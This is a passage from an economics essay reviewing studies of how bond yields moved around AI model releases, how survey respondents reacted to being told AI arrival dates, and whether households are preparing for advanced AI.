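On the simplest reading, each release made investors expect less growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

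Added up over 30 releases, these figures would mean that investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.9 percentage points. Their estimate would therefore have had to start at 2.9% a year or more, which amounts to almost 60% over 30 years. It is hard to believe that typical bond investors thought this in November 2022. The other version implies that releases lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. But professional forecasters' median forecast of productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, according to *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026). Investors could have become more optimistic between releases and less optimistic around them, but it isn't clear why they would.

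#### Wealth moving to owners of risky assets

Maresca's second model avoids this problem because people who buy safe bonds can expect to become poorer while the economy as a whole grows faster. A related explanation doesn't require anyone to become poorer. If AI makes wealthy investors richer and they save most of their gains, more money goes into bonds and yields fall. Both explanations fit the direction of the result, but the bond yields Andrews and Farboodi studied can't show whose expectations changed.

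#### Safer government debt

Yields could also fall because faster growth makes it easier for the US government to repay its debt. According to official budget estimates used in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026), if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending, on programmes such as pensions, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would raise revenue by more than spending, so bondholders benefit from it even if they own no shares in technology companies.

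The article estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully allowed for it, though it elsewhere puts the figure at about 1 point. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. On the lower estimate, each release would have had to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 points a year, which is much more plausible than the changes in the simplest reading. The article also warns that Congress might spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

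Other prices count against this explanation. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the cost of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases. Yields on company bonds also fell, although safer government debt wouldn't directly make companies more likely to repay their own debt. This evidence isn't decisive, because news about AI might also make some companies safer.

#### Why disappointing models didn't raise yields

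If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 releases when the Metaculus date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't actually bad news. The average forecast on another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by 1.3 points around the 17 "faster" releases and by 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" ones. Most of these changes come from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters later became so confident that the forecast could barely rise. Still, investors may care more about what AI will eventually do than about when it passes a particular test.

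#### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample are closed, meaning that only the company that built them can freely run or modify them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, and used a sample of 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median open one, measured over a window of 15 trading days on either side. Across all releases, the change was close to zero.

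Changes in the expected arrival date don't easily explain this, because Metaculus forecasts moved in much the same way around both kinds of release. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yields between releases when the forecast date moved earlier and those when it moved later, which contradicts Andrews and Farboodi's result. The two studies use different samples, and a few dozen releases are too few to show which is right.

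Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from AI. An advance in closed models may mostly benefit a few large companies, whereas one in open models may lead many firms to borrow to build their own systems. Bond yields could then respond to who owns AI even if no investor had changed their mind about when it would arrive. Alternatively, other news may have moved yields around the release dates. Andrews and Farboodi got similar results after controlling for surprises in economic data, market volatility and the tone of news coverage. They also got similar results after dropping up to three releases, though dropping two or three sometimes made the results statistically insignificant. These checks make coincidence less likely but can't rule it out.

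### Telling the public a date

Markets combine the beliefs of many people, but the richest investors have the most influence. A survey gives everyone equal weight, and researchers can tell different people different dates. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 US adults that AI capable of threatening jobs would come in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to their support for government responses such as retraining workers. Press accounts conflict on whether it affected how much they worried about their jobs.

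Because the researchers assigned the dates, any difference between the groups should come from the date rather than from, say, younger people both expecting AI sooner and worrying more. But each group had at most about 800 people. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, two groups of that size can differ by about 5 percentage points by chance, so the study could easily miss a small effect.

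People who were told a date may also not have believed it. Someone who read in 2024 that AI would threaten jobs within two years may have thought the claim absurd. Even people who believed it might not have changed their views on policy. Retraining takes time, so a person might think it too late to start retraining for 2026 and too early to start for 2060, and give the same answer in both cases. The experiment measures how a single announcement affects opinions, which is useful for a government deciding whether to publicise forecasts, but it can't show what people would do if they became convinced that AI was close.

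The public might respond more to a description of what AI will do than to a date. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to act. Reading a fictional politician's warning about AI and automation raised demand for action by 6.7 points, while reading an optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

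Far fewer people acted on these opinions. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed it when given a link at the end of the survey. Since so few followed through on something that takes a minute, what people say they would do about AI is a poor guide to what they will do, especially for steps like retraining that take months or years. The 3% may still understate their concern, because some people may have been tired of the survey or unwilling to sign in public, and neither would stop them from changing career.

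### Whether households are preparing

There is little good evidence on whether people save, study or choose jobs differently because of the date they expect. Total savings wouldn't reveal much, since different beliefs about the same arrival date can push them in opposite directions:

| What a household expects from AI | Effect on its saving now | Effect on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone will be much richer | Less | Up |
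| Everyone may die | Less | Up |
| Its own wages will disappear | More | Down |
| Its wealth on the arrival date will decide its share of AI | More | Up, in Maresca's 2025 model |

If half of all households saved more because they feared for their wages and the other half saved less because they expected to be rich, total saving might not change. Researchers would learn more by asking the same people each year when they expect AI to affect their jobs and tracking their pension contributions and training. Even then, people who expect AI early may differ from others in other ways. Software engineers, for example, probably hear more about AI than nurses do and also have more money to save.

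People who don't act may still be taking the date into account. In the survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the public's median forecast was for only a small decline in the share of people working, about what an ageing population would cause anyway. Someone who believes this has little reason to change career or save more, even if they think very capable AI is only a few years away.

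Some people told Elmore, a campaigner against advanced AI, that they had ruled out a PhD, but people who ask such a campaigner for career advice are hardly typical. The hepatitis C patients who put off treatment are better evidence that ordinary people can respond to an expected date. But their doctors could tell them how long it was safe to wait, while a worker who hears that advanced AI may arrive in 2028 or 2050 usually has no comparable advice about what to do differently.
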